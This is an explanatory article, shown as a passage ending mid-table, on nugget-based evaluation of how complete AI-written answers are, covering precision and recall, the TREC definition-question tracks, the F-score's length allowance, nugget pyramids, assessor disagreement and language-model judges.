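# Measuring the completeness of AI outputs with nugget-based evaluation

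## What separates a complete answer from a correct one?

Nugget-based evaluation scores a written answer by how many facts from a reference list it contains. Each fact, called a nugget, is worded so that a person can decide yes or no whether an answer contains it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began developing the method in 2003, when Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, tried it on computer-generated answers to questions such as "What is mold?". Since 2024, language models have taken over much of the work. The method measures completeness, and an entirely correct answer can still be incomplete.

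Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The doctor asks an AI system what to know about simvastatin first, and gets this summary:

> Simvastatin lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol. One of its brand names is Zocor. The 80 mg dose carries a higher risk of muscle damage than lower doses. Patients should contact their doctor immediately if they notice muscle pain, weakness or dark urine.

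All four sentences agree with a safety notice from the US drug regulator, the FDA (2011). The notice also lists clarithromycin among the medicines that patients must not take with simvastatin, but the summary omits this. Clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, which raises the level of simvastatin in the blood and the risk of rhabdomyolysis, a rare but potentially fatal breakdown of muscle. Britain's NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service says that if the antibiotic is essential, the patient must stop simvastatin for the length of the course. A doctor who checked the summary line by line would find no error, but could still harm the patient by prescribing both drugs together.

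### Precision and recall

Two fractions keep correctness and completeness apart. Both come from research on search engines, where they count documents; for written answers they count facts.

Precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

Recall = required facts that the answer contains ÷ all required facts

The summary makes four claims and all four are correct, so its precision is 4/4, or 1. Recall needs something more, a list of what this doctor had to know. A pharmacist might write:

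1. Simvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol.
2. Muscle pain, weakness or dark urine can be signs of muscle damage.
3. Patients must not take clarithromycin with simvastatin.
4. If clarithromycin is essential, the patient must stop simvastatin during the course.

The summary contains facts 1 and 2, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Facts 3 and 4 are omissions because the answer needed them but does not contain them. The brand name and the warning about the 80 mg dose count towards precision but do not raise recall, because the pharmacist did not ask for them.

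A recall of 0.5 is rightly low. But if the pharmacist had listed twenty facts and the summary had contained eighteen, recall would have been 0.9 with the same two omissions and the same danger to the patient. One remedy is to weight the facts by importance. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the subject. They convert these ratings to an importance between 0 and 1. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts in the answer divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. If the pharmacist's four facts had importances of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the summary contained only the first two, its weighted recall would be 0.75/2.75, or about 0.27.

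Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. An answer of one true sentence has perfect precision, and, as Voorhees pointed out, a system that returned its entire document collection would have perfect recall on every question. Jafari and colleagues saw a milder form of the second problem when they compared six language models on 200 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, and had the highest recall of the six (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). But GPT-4o-mini reached nearly the same recall (42.6%) with about five claims per reference fact, and had the highest precision of the six.

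Jafari and colleagues conclude that, overall, models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This was true of all six models on biographies and on prompts drawn from web documents, but of only three on LongFact. The models were small or already dated, so the figures are more useful for showing how precision and recall can differ than for describing current systems.

### Why checking every sentence misses an omission

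Most tools for checking facts in AI-written text check only the claims that the text makes. *FActScore* (2023), an early and widely used one, splits a biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. It looks up each fact in a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. Human fact-checkers do much the same. This method does not reveal that the clarithromycin warning is missing, because the answer has no sentence about it to look up. More careful checking would only increase confidence in the four sentences that were already correct.

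*FActScore* illustrates a limitation of its own measure with a short biography of Mary I of England. The biography covers her parents, her exclusion from the line of succession, the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, and the date she became queen. It scores high on precision even though it never explains how she returned to the succession, which is the main thing a reader would want to know. A related weakness is that the measure does not penalize a model for writing less or declining to answer.

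Completeness also depends on who is asking. If the simvastatin summary is for a patient who takes no other medicine and wants to know what the drug does and which symptoms to watch for, facts 3 and 4 are no longer needed. Recall then rises from 0.5 to 1 and precision doesn't change, though the text is the same. Judging completeness therefore requires a statement of what the reader needed as well as the answer.

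Researchers have tried to avoid writing that statement. Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed counting the supported facts in an answer and dividing by a target number K, with the score capped at 1. If K is 4, the simvastatin summary gets full marks even though it contains the wrong facts, because the formula only counts them. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) raise similar objections in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, arguing that a suitable K is hard to choose and that the score does not identify the missing facts.

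They accept that nobody can in practice draw up a definitive set of facts that an answer should contain, so they fix a collection of texts in advance and assume that it holds all the key information for the question. Jafari and colleagues do something similar, building their reference list from whatever documents a search returns. These are reasonable ways to make the problem tractable, but a perfect score then means only that an answer is complete relative to those texts. For example, the FDA's notice has a box headed "Facts about simvastatin" that does not mention clarithromycin, so a reference list drawn from that box alone would not reveal that an answer had left clarithromycin out.

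### Judging one answer and ranking many systems

The doctor in the example is an overseer, a person or team that has one answer and must decide whether to act on it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the human-oversight rules of the EU's AI Act, describes the same kind of decision for high-risk AI systems. Overseers should be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or override a system's output, and should stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. The system's average performance is only background for that decision.

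Researchers originally built nugget scoring to find out which of many systems works best. They used it at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's yearly shared evaluation of search and answering systems. According to NIST's *About TREC*, NIST and the US Department of Defense started the conference in 1992. Every group receives the same questions, called "topics", and submits one or more runs. A run is one system's answers to the whole set. Assessors then judge the answers. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) explains that NIST hires and trains these assessors, most of whom are retired intelligence analysts. Seventy-three groups from 23 countries took part in 2025.

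The most popular part of that year's programme dealt with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 105 questions, with answers of up to 400 words. The organisers use nuggets to measure how complete an answer is, and separately check each sentence against the document it cites. In that check, the assessors judge only whether the cited document supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

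TREC scores are usually averages over all the topics, so they can hide large differences between individual answers. A run with a mean recall of 0.8 over 105 questions might consist of 105 answers that each contain four-fifths of the required facts, or of 84 complete answers and 21 that contain none. Mean recall ranks the two runs equally, but an overseer who relies on one of those 21 answers has none of the facts they need.

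Rankings also stay stable despite a good deal of error in the judging. Soboroff and Awad note that assessors disagree about which documents are relevant to a topic, and that the same assessor will judge differently on another day. Comparisons between search methods still hold. One likely reason is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score by about the same amount. Similarly, studies of early TREC collections found that the relevant documents assessors had never seen were concentrated in particular topics but spread evenly across runs. Comparisons between systems therefore stayed fair, but results on the affected topics were unreliable.

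The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of items, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the number of pairs. Say that human assessors rank four systems A, B, C, D and a computer program ranks them A, C, B, D. There are six pairs:

| Pair | Assessors put first | Program puts first | Same order? |
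|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | B | yes |
| C and D | C | C | yes |

Tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The meaning of a given value depends on the number of systems. With four systems, swapping two neighbours lowers tau by about 0.33. With nine, there are 36 pairs, so the same swap lowers it by less than 0.06.

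Much of the recent work uses tau to test model judges, which are language models that grade the output of other systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on about 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889, meaning they put two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Two others reached 0.667, or six wrong pairs, and the last reached 0.167. Agreement on single contests was much weaker, with a median kappa of 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So a judge can often disagree with people on individual contests and still rank the systems in nearly the right order, provided its mistakes roughly balance out over thousands of contests. Nine systems were too few for tau alone to show whether the mistakes were random or biased.

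A checker that is worse at judging single facts can still give a more accurate average if its errors cancel out. In the *FActScore* experiments, a checker built on ChatGPT was better at verifying individual facts than one built on the smaller LLaMA model, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that the source did not support. The LLaMA checker made errors in both directions. On biographies that ChatGPT had written, human annotators found 58.3% of the facts supported, while the LLaMA checker estimated 58.7% and the ChatGPT checker 65.1%. On biographies from Perplexity AI, the ChatGPT checker's estimate was the closer one.

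The same is true of nugget scores produced by language models. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found good agreement with human assessors on the ranking of runs but low agreement within single topics, and it describes the framework as "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, point out that even a majority vote among several model judges does not guarantee a reliable verdict on any one item. They single out items on which the panel largely agrees but may still be wrong, which many methods for spotting doubtful verdicts overlook.

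TREC now has a track for model judges, AutoJudge. According to NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026), the track ranks judges by how well their labels correlate with the assessors' and analyses how they fail. An overseer would want to know, more specifically, how many of the answers a judge passed as complete lacked a fact the reader needed.

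## How did the original nugget method score an answer?

Until 2003, most of the questions NIST used to test question-answering systems had one short answer, such as the number of calories in a Big Mac, so an assessor could mark each response right or wrong. A question like "Who is Colin Powell?" calls for partial credit, because a response may contain only some of the facts that a good answer needs. Voorhees developed a way to give partial credit in a pilot study for AQUAINT, a research programme that the US Department of Defense sponsored to widen the range of questions computers could answer.

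### The 2003 pilot

NIST's assessors searched a set of news articles for people and things to ask about, and wrote 25 questions beginning "Who is" or "What is". The assessor who wrote each question also wrote a definition, generally a paragraph or two long. Six research groups then submitted eight runs, which Voorhees labelled A to H. A response was a list of text fragments with the most important first. It could be any length, but the groups knew that unnecessary material would count against them.

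Two assessors judged each response independently: the person who wrote the question and one other. They first gave it two overall marks out of ten, one for content and one for organisation. Voorhees used these marks as a guide to how a more exact formula should rank the systems. Question writers and second assessors both ranked system F first and A second, with C and H in the last two places, but they ordered the four systems in between differently. Voorhees attributed the variation in marks largely to different interpretations of "organisation".

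The nuggets came in a second round of judging, which had three stages:

1. The assessor wrote a list of nuggets for the question, using the author's definition and everything the eight systems had returned.
2. The assessor decided which nuggets were vital, meaning that a definition had to contain them to be good.
3. The assessor went through each response and marked where each nugget appeared. A repeated nugget got only one mark, so a system gained nothing by repeating itself.

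NIST adopted the method at TREC the same year for 50 definition questions, and in 2004 and 2005 used it for "Other" questions. Each "Other" question came at the end of a series about one subject, such as Franz Kafka, and asked for anything of interest that the earlier questions had not covered. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees describes the judging as two steps. Nugget creation is writing the list and choosing the vital nuggets, and nugget assignment is marking each response.

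### Writing and matching nuggets

*Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) reproduces the nugget list for "What is the Cassini space probe?". The list has 16 nuggets, eight of them vital, written like notes, such as "seven year journey", "Titan 4-B Rocket" and "four year study mission".

An assessor checked passages against this list. One passage, from a 1997 news report, mentioned the probe's 32 kilograms of plutonium fuel and its seven-year journey, and the assessor assigned it two vital nuggets. A second passage described a plan to send a smaller probe, Huygens, into the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan and to parachute instruments to the surface to look for oceans of ethane. The assessor assigned it three nuggets, but only the one about Titan's atmosphere was vital. An answer consisting of these two passages would contain three of the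 eight vital nuggets. The assessor judged matches by meaning, so a passage could use different wording from the list.

Nuggets that were not vital were later called "okay". The assessor is happy to see an okay nugget in an answer but does not require it. For AARP, the American organisation for older people, *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) lists four vital nuggets: it has more than 30 million members, it is the largest organisation for seniors, it is the largest dues-paying organisation, and people can join from age 50. The okay nuggets include its reliance on volunteers and its spending on research and education.

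Voorhees wanted a system to lose marks for leaving out a vital nugget or returning material that was not on the list, but neither to gain nor to lose marks for including an okay nugget.

The score therefore depends heavily on the label, and the assessors had no firm rule for choosing it. In *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin object to the labels for "What is Bausch & Lomb?". The assessor marked the company's operations in 50 countries as vital, but not the location of its headquarters in Rochester, New York. Hildebrandt and colleagues thought the headquarters mattered more, and doubted that any system could learn to predict such choices.

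### Why length replaced precision

Once an assessor had marked the nuggets, recall was easy to compute, but precision was not, because it requires the total number of facts in the response, including those not on the list. In a trial before the pilot, assessors tried to count all the facts and found the task unworkable. Voorhees gives an example from a response about the actor Christopher Reeve: "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". This might be one fact about a role, or four: Reeve is in the film, the film is a remake, ABC is showing it, and it is on this Sunday.

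Recall alone would reward a system for returning everything, so Voorhees also measured length, an idea borrowed from the evaluation of automatic summaries. She reasoned that people would prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content. Each vital or okay nugget in a response adds 100 characters, not counting spaces, to the response's length allowance. A response within its allowance has a precision of 1, and a longer one loses precision in proportion to the share of its length that exceeds the allowance.

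This "precision" is based on length, not on the share of claims that are correct. A false sentence lowers the score no more than a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length, and doesn't lower it at all if the response is still within its allowance. The score measures completeness with a penalty for excess length, so anyone who needs to know whether an answer is accurate has to check that separately.

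### The formula

For one answer to one question:

Recall R = vital nuggets in the answer ÷ vital nuggets on the list

Allowance = 100 characters × all nuggets in the answer, vital or okay

Precision P = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ length

F = (b² + 1)PR ÷ (b²P + R)

The score of a run is the average of F over all the questions.

The number b sets the balance between recall and precision. F is a weighted harmonic mean, so 1/F is a weighted average of 1/P and 1/R, with precision given a weight of 1/(b² + 1). If b is 1, precision and recall count equally. If b is 3, precision has a tenth of the weight, and if b is 5, it has less than 4%. Voorhees used 5 in the pilot, calling the value arbitrary but in keeping with the emphasis on content in the first round of judging. NIST kept 5 for TREC 2003 and changed to 3 for 2004 and 2005.

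Voorhees illustrates the marking with the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The assessor listed three vital nuggets (actor, accident, and treatment or therapy) and three okay ones (his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography, and his activism on human embryo research). One response had five fragments totalling about 170 characters. It described Reeve as an actor, mentioned the riding accident that paralysed him, and called him a spokesman for the cause, but did not mention treatment.

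The response contained two of the three vital nuggets, so R is 2/3. It also contained one okay nugget, which brought its allowance to 300 characters. The response was well under that limit, so P is 1. With b = 5, F is (26 × 1 × 0.667) ÷ (25 × 1 + 0.667), or about 0.68.

Suppose the system had added irrelevant text until the response reached 1,500 characters. R would still be 2/3, but P would fall to 300/1,500, or 0.2. If the response were the same length but the added text mentioned Reeve's treatment, R would be 1, the allowance would be 400, and P would be about 0.27.

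| Answer | R | P | F, b = 5 | F, b = 3 | F, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 characters, treatment missing | 0.67 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 1,500 characters, treatment missing | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 1,500 characters, treatment included | 1 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

With b = 5, making the answer almost nine times as long lowers its score by only about 0.06. If the extra text contains the missing nugget, the score instead rises by more than 0.2. A system that could not tell which facts mattered would therefore do well to return a lot of text. With b = 3, the score drops further if the extra text lacks the nugget, but still rises if it contains it. With b = 1, the score drops in both cases.

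An overseer also can't tell from F alone what is wrong with an answer. With b = 5, the score of a response with all three vital nuggets and no okay ones would fall to 0.68 only at about 4,050 characters. The short response that omits Reeve's treatment gets the same score, although its fault is leaving out something the assessor thought essential rather than wasting the reader's time. To find omissions, an overseer needs recall by itself and, more usefully, the list of vital nuggets that the assessor did not find.

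### How the pilot ranked the systems

Voorhees computed the average F-scores twice with b set to 5, once from the question authors' judgments and once from the second assessors'.

| System | Average length (characters) | F, authors | F, second assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 0.671 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
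| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 0.365 |

The two sets of judgments put 27 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.93. Only D and G changed places, and their scores were almost identical both times. For the overall marks from the first round, tau was 0.71. The F-scores also agreed with the assessors' broad preferences in that round, with F and A at the top and C and H at the bottom. This was good evidence that the method could rank systems, although the test was small, with eight runs and 25 questions.

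The scores were less stable than the ranking. The second assessors' judgments raised every system's score by between 0.035 and 0.109. That hardly affects the ranking, but it would matter to anyone setting a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.6, for example, two systems would pass on the authors' judgments and five on the second assessors'.

The ranking also depended on b. As Voorhees lowered b, the terse system G rose from fourth place to first, F slipped to second and then third, and B, which returned whole sentences and had the longest responses, dropped from sixth to last. Voorhees considered this useful because b could be set to suit different users, but it also meant that the top-ranked system depended on an arbitrary choice of b.

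### Long answers at TREC 2003

The weakness that the Reeve example suggests soon showed up in practice. *TREC2003 QA at BBN* (Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel) describes a deliberately simple baseline that BBN Technologies submitted shortly after its official runs. For each question, the program searched for documents about the subject and copied out the sentences that mentioned it. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared, and stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters. The team chose such a high limit because the F-score favoured recall.

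BBN's baseline scored 0.49, higher than every run from any other group. BBN's three official runs, which used much more elaborate language analysis, scored 0.52, 0.52 and 0.56. According to Voorhees's overview of the 2004 track, an analysis of the 2003 results found that two runs needed to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was really better. BBN's best run was only 0.065 ahead of its baseline, too small a lead for that level of confidence.

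Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Systems for answering definition questions may still have been immature, or long answers may have "fooled" the F-score with b = 5. The second explanation is better supported. Hildebrandt and colleagues, who had entered a system from MIT, recalculated the scores with different values of b. BBN's best run averaged 2,059 characters per answer, and the MIT run averaged 620. With b = 5, BBN scored 0.555 and MIT scored 0.309. With b = 1, the gap almost disappeared, and the MIT run did much better than the baseline.

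A group could gain little by writing more concisely. According to BBN's own figures, perfect precision on every question would have raised its best run's average from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

NIST lowered b to 3 the following year, after concluding that 5 favoured recall too heavily. Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that no value is correct, because the right balance depends on the user. They suggest that a student writing a term paper would want high recall, while someone reading answers on a small handheld device would want the opposite. The doctor checking on simvastatin is closer to the student, since missing a warning could do much more harm than spending a minute on an extra paragraph.

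### Questions with few vital nuggets

If an answer contains no vital nuggets, R and F are both 0, even if the answer contains every okay nugget.

The effect is greatest when the list has very few vital nuggets. One question in 2005 was about the F16 fighter aircraft. The assessor's only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974", so an answer that described the aircraft in detail but left out that date scored zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman argue that finding a single nugget of this kind is often a matter of luck. With two vital nuggets, a concise answer that contains one of them scores about 0.5.

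One mistake by an assessor can then change a score completely. Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted three identical runs to TREC 2003. On the question "Who is Alger Hiss?", one run received an F-score of 0.671 and the other two received zero.

Lin and Demner-Fushman counted how many questions had only one or two vital nuggets and how many had a median score of zero, meaning that at least half of all the runs scored zero on that question. Their separate paper, *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), gives the average number of vital nuggets per question.

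| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 64 | 75 |
| Average number of vital nuggets | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Questions with one vital nugget | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Questions with two vital nuggets | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Questions with a median score of zero | 22 | 41 | 44 |

Short lists of vital nuggets explain only some of the zero medians. In 2004, the median score was zero on 41 questions, but only 17 questions had one or two vital nuggets. At least 24 of the 41 therefore had three or more, and half the runs still found none of them. Part of the reason must be that the systems were poor, because they did no better on questions that did not use nuggets. That year, the median was also zero on 212 of the 230 questions with a single short answer.

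But a person did not score well either. *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, by Voorhees and Dang, reports an experiment in which someone at the University of Maryland wrote what he thought were good nuggets for each of the 75 Other questions. NIST's assessors judged his answers along with the rest. He averaged 0.299, ahead of the best automatic run (0.248), but his recall was only 0.296. Voorhees and Dang suggest that people may simply differ about what is interesting. They also caution against treating his score as a ceiling for systems, because he wrote short answers and sometimes repeated facts from earlier in the series, which did not count. Even so, a low score on these questions is weak evidence that an answer is bad, since the writer and the assessor may only have disagreed about what was vital.

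The organisers' immediate problem was that a question on which most runs score zero does little to separate them. Voorhees (2005), in *Using Question Series To Evaluate Question Answering System Effectiveness*, explains that such questions can also make the results look far more reliable than they probably are, because the usual test of reliability is based on how much scores vary, and these scores cluster at zero.

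Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed weighting each nugget by the number of assessors who considered it vital. *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Lin and Kelly, 2006) reports that NIST tried this in 2006. In 2005, NIST had dealt with the zeros by using a combined score for each series of questions as its main measure. Short-answer questions made up half of that score, questions that asked for a list of names or similar items made up a quarter, and the Other question made up the remaining quarter. When Voorhees applied this measure to the 2004 runs, only four of the 64 series had a median of zero.

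The combined score is better for comparing systems, but it can hide a complete failure on the open-ended "Other" questions. In 2004 the University of Wales, Bangor, had the third-best overall score of 28 groups. Its run did well on the short-answer questions, but the Other questions contributed 0.000 to its score.

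## Do human assessors agree on what a complete answer needs?

Before anyone can compute a nugget score, an assessor has to decide which facts to list, which of them are vital, and which of them an answer contains. Two pharmacists checking the simvastatin summary could disagree on any of these decisions. One might list the muscle risk of the 80 mg dose while the other leaves it off. Both might list that simvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol, but only one might call it vital. Or they might agree that the clarithromycin warning is vital but disagree about whether an answer contains it when the answer says only that some antibiotics are unsafe with simvastatin.

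Researchers have studied disagreement about the importance of nuggets most closely, partly because it is the easiest to study: they can give an existing list of nuggets to more people and ask them to label the importance of each one. They know much less about whether two people would write the same list.

### Which facts belong on the list

The 2003 pilot came closest to a direct test, because its two assessors each wrote a list of nuggets for every question. The tau of 0.93 between their rankings of the systems therefore reflects every kind of disagreement between them. Voorhees concluded that people generally agree on the concepts a definition should contain.

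System rankings are only indirect evidence of whether assessors agree on what a complete answer needs. Voorhees did not report how many nuggets the two lists had in common, and quite different lists can produce the same ranking. Suppose one assessor lists five facts about mold and the other lists five different ones. A system that finds four-fifths of the important facts about mold will probably beat one that finds two-fifths, whichever list is used. Both assessors also had the question author's definition and the responses of all eight systems. Without that shared material, their lists might have differed more.

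The University of Maryland writer who answered the "Other" questions in 2005 started from his own idea of a good answer, and his recall was low. But the score doesn't show whether he rejected the facts he left out or never came across them.

Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, discuss having several assessors write nugget lists from scratch, but this was ruled out because it would have taken too much work. Besides the extra writing, someone would have had to align the lists, deciding whether one assessor's broad nugget matched two narrow ones on another list, or whether one fact implied another. Such decisions can be awkward even within a single list. For example, NIST's list for AARP includes both "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements" as separate nuggets.

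The main studies of nugget importance therefore kept NIST's lists fixed. Lin and Demner-Fushman acknowledge that this can miss important nuggets that nobody identified. Having nine more people label the same list does not add facts that the original assessor overlooked.

### Which facts are vital

Lin and Demner-Fushman recruited nine people to relabel the nuggets for the 189 definition and Other questions of TREC 2003, 2004 and 2005. Some were graduate students in computer science or library and information science, and others were volunteers from the question-answering community. They saw the questions and NIST's lists but no documents, and were told to make snap judgments.

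Lin and Demner-Fushman then rescored all the runs with each person's labels and compared the new rankings with the official ones. The average tau was 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005. They write that researchers usually consider anything above 0.8 good and aim for 0.9. The 72 runs of 2005 form 2,556 pairs, so a tau of 0.884 means that a new assessor's labels reversed the order of roughly 150 pairs on average. Nobody can say which order was right for those pairs, because NIST's assessors had no better claim than the nine new ones to know what makes a good definition.

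Different people's labels can produce similar rankings but very different scores. For 2004, two of the nine people's labels produced rankings close to the official one, with taus of 0.932 and 0.908. The median score was zero on 29 of the 64 questions under the first person's labels and on 49 under the second person's.

Some of this disagreement may have come from unclear wording. NIST's assessors wrote the nuggets as notes for themselves, so a newcomer had to guess what an entry such as "seven year journey" referred to and why it was included. Lin and Demner-Fushman could not separate such misunderstandings from real differences of opinion.

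NIST ran its own version at TREC 2006, with its own assessors. Eight of them labelled the nuggets for each of the 75 Other questions, and the primary assessor, who had written the list, labelled it a second time later. That gave nine sets of labels per question. Dang and Lin print the full set for one subject, the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward:

| Nugget | Primary assessor, first time | Primary assessor, second time | Other seven assessors | Total "vital" labels |
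|---|---|---|---|---|
| The couple had a long courtship | vital | okay | 2 vital | 3 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | okay | 3 vital | 3 |
| The Queen made them Earl and Countess of Wessex | okay | okay | 4 vital | 4 |
| His siblings' marriages all ended in divorce | okay | okay | 2 vital | 2 |
| He arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | okay | okay | 0 vital | 0 |
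| They married in St George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | vital | 4 vital | 6 |

The assessors agreed unanimously on only one of the eight nuggets, the photo, which none of them considered vital. Among the other seven, the couple's titles got as many "vital" votes as the chapel, although the primary assessor twice marked the titles as "okay" rather than "vital".

The primary assessor also changed a label, first marking the courtship as vital and later as not vital. With this change, recall would have fallen from 1/2 to 0 for an answer that mentioned the courtship but not the chapel, and risen from 1/2 to 1 for an answer that mentioned the chapel but not the courtship.

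### Nugget pyramids

Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy was to keep all the labels and count them, an idea they adapted from a method for judging summaries that Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004. People who summarise the same documents choose partly different content, and *The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good. In their method, several people each write a summary, and annotators identify the pieces of information, or "content units", in them. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries it appears in, so a unit found in four summaries gets a weight of four. Stacked by weight, the units usually form a pyramid, with a few at the top and many at the bottom. A good new summary should use units from the top before those lower down.

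In a nugget pyramid, people vote on an existing list of facts, so the weights show how many people consider a fact vital once they have seen it. The weights in a summary pyramid show how many people chose to include the fact unprompted. The nugget version takes much less work, but it doesn't show which facts people would have thought of for themselves.

The calculation has two steps:

Weight of a nugget = its "vital" votes ÷ the most votes that any nugget on the list received

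Weighted recall = total weight of the nuggets in the answer ÷ total weight of all nuggets on the list

This is the same kind of weighted recall that Jafari and colleagues later computed from a language model's ratings. With only one assessor, every vital nugget has a weight of 1 and every okay nugget has a weight of 0, which gives the original formula. Precision is calculated as before.

For Prince Edward, the chapel has the most votes (six), so its weight is 1. The titles have a weight of 4/6, the courtship and the Queen's delight 3/6 each, the divorces 2/6, and the photo 0. The weights add up to 3.

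An answer that mentions only the chapel and the courtship contains both nuggets that the primary assessor first labeled vital, so its recall under those labels is 1. An answer that mentions only the Queen's delight and the new titles contains neither, so its recall is 0. The pyramid makes this gap much smaller, giving the first answer a recall of (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5, and the second a recall of (0.5 + 0.67)/3, or 0.39.

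The wedding was a hard case, and assessors agreed more about AARP. Lin and Demner-Fushman built a pyramid for it from ten sets of labels, and the weights largely matched the original assessor's choices. The four nuggets that assessor had labelled vital had weights between 0.7 and 1, and none of the five labelled okay had a weight above 0.2.

A pyramid should represent a group of assessors better than any one member does. To test this, Lin and Demner-Fushman ranked the runs with a pyramid built from all ten sets of labels and compared that ranking with the rankings from each assessor's labels alone. The average taus were 0.936 for 2003, 0.941 for 2004 and 0.927 for 2005, significantly higher than the earlier averages, which compared each of the nine new assessors with NIST. The comparison favours the pyramid a little, since each assessor supplied a tenth of its votes.

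Most of this gain came from adding a second assessor, which produced a statistically significant improvement in tau. Adding more assessors produced no further significant improvement, but Lin and Demner-Fushman still recommend about five because extra votes also reduced the number of questions with a median score of zero.

The 2006 trial used the pyramid in a live TREC evaluation of 59 runs from 27 groups. The extra labelling took each assessor a couple of hours. To test whether the pyramid was better at separating good runs from bad ones, Dang and Lin counted the pairs of runs with a statistically significant difference in score, limiting the chance of even one false difference among all 1,711 pairs to 5%. Single-assessor scores separated 557 pairs. Pyramid scores separated 617, about a tenth more, but still found no significant difference in nearly two-thirds of the pairs.

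Dang and Lin also measured how closely the two kinds of score agreed, using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when plotting one score against the other gives an exact rising straight line. The correlation was 0.987 for the average scores of runs and 0.870 for scores on single questions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line based on the other accounts for, about 97% for runs and 76% for single questions. The primary assessor's opinion went into both scores, so agreement with a wholly separate panel would probably have been lower.

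The figure for single questions matters more to an overseer. At that level, about a quarter of the variation in pyramid scores is unrelated to the primary assessor's score. Dang and colleagues report that 16.4% of the time, an answer scored zero under the primary assessor's labels but above zero under the pyramid. Those answers contained nothing that the primary assessor considered vital, but at least one fact that another assessor did.

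### Whether an answer contains a fact

Some groups at TREC submitted the same answers in more than one run, and assessors judged each run separately. Since the nugget list and its labels did not change, any difference in score between identical answers had to come from how assessors matched the answers to the nuggets.

In 2004, 13 pairs of runs had identical answers to the 64 Other questions. According to figures Voorhees published, the scores for these identical answers differed in 47 of the 832 comparisons, or about 6%. The differences changed a run's average by at most 0.012. One pair had different scores on ten questions but the same average to three decimal places. NIST tried to limit such differences by having one assessor judge all the runs for a question before moving to the next, but it left the remaining differences uncorrected because they showed how much error the judging contained.

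The 6% probably understates how hard matching is. Most of those questions had a median score of zero, and it is easy to score an answer consistently when it contains little or nothing on the list.

Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-assessor consistency in question answering*, looked at how consistently assessors judged individual nuggets. They found answers by hand for the 30 questions in a 2006 TREC task on relationships between people, organisations or things, and submitted the same 137 text fragments twice. NIST's assessors judged both copies, and marked about 13% of the nuggets as present in one copy and absent from the other. The totals were still close, at 86 and 89 nuggets, because the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out.

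The group measured consistency by overlap, meaning the number of nuggets that an assessor found both times divided by the number found at least once. The average was 0.85, but individual assessors ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. The type of question made an even larger difference:

| Type of question | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | What evidence is there for transport of drugs from Mexico to the US? | 0.97 |
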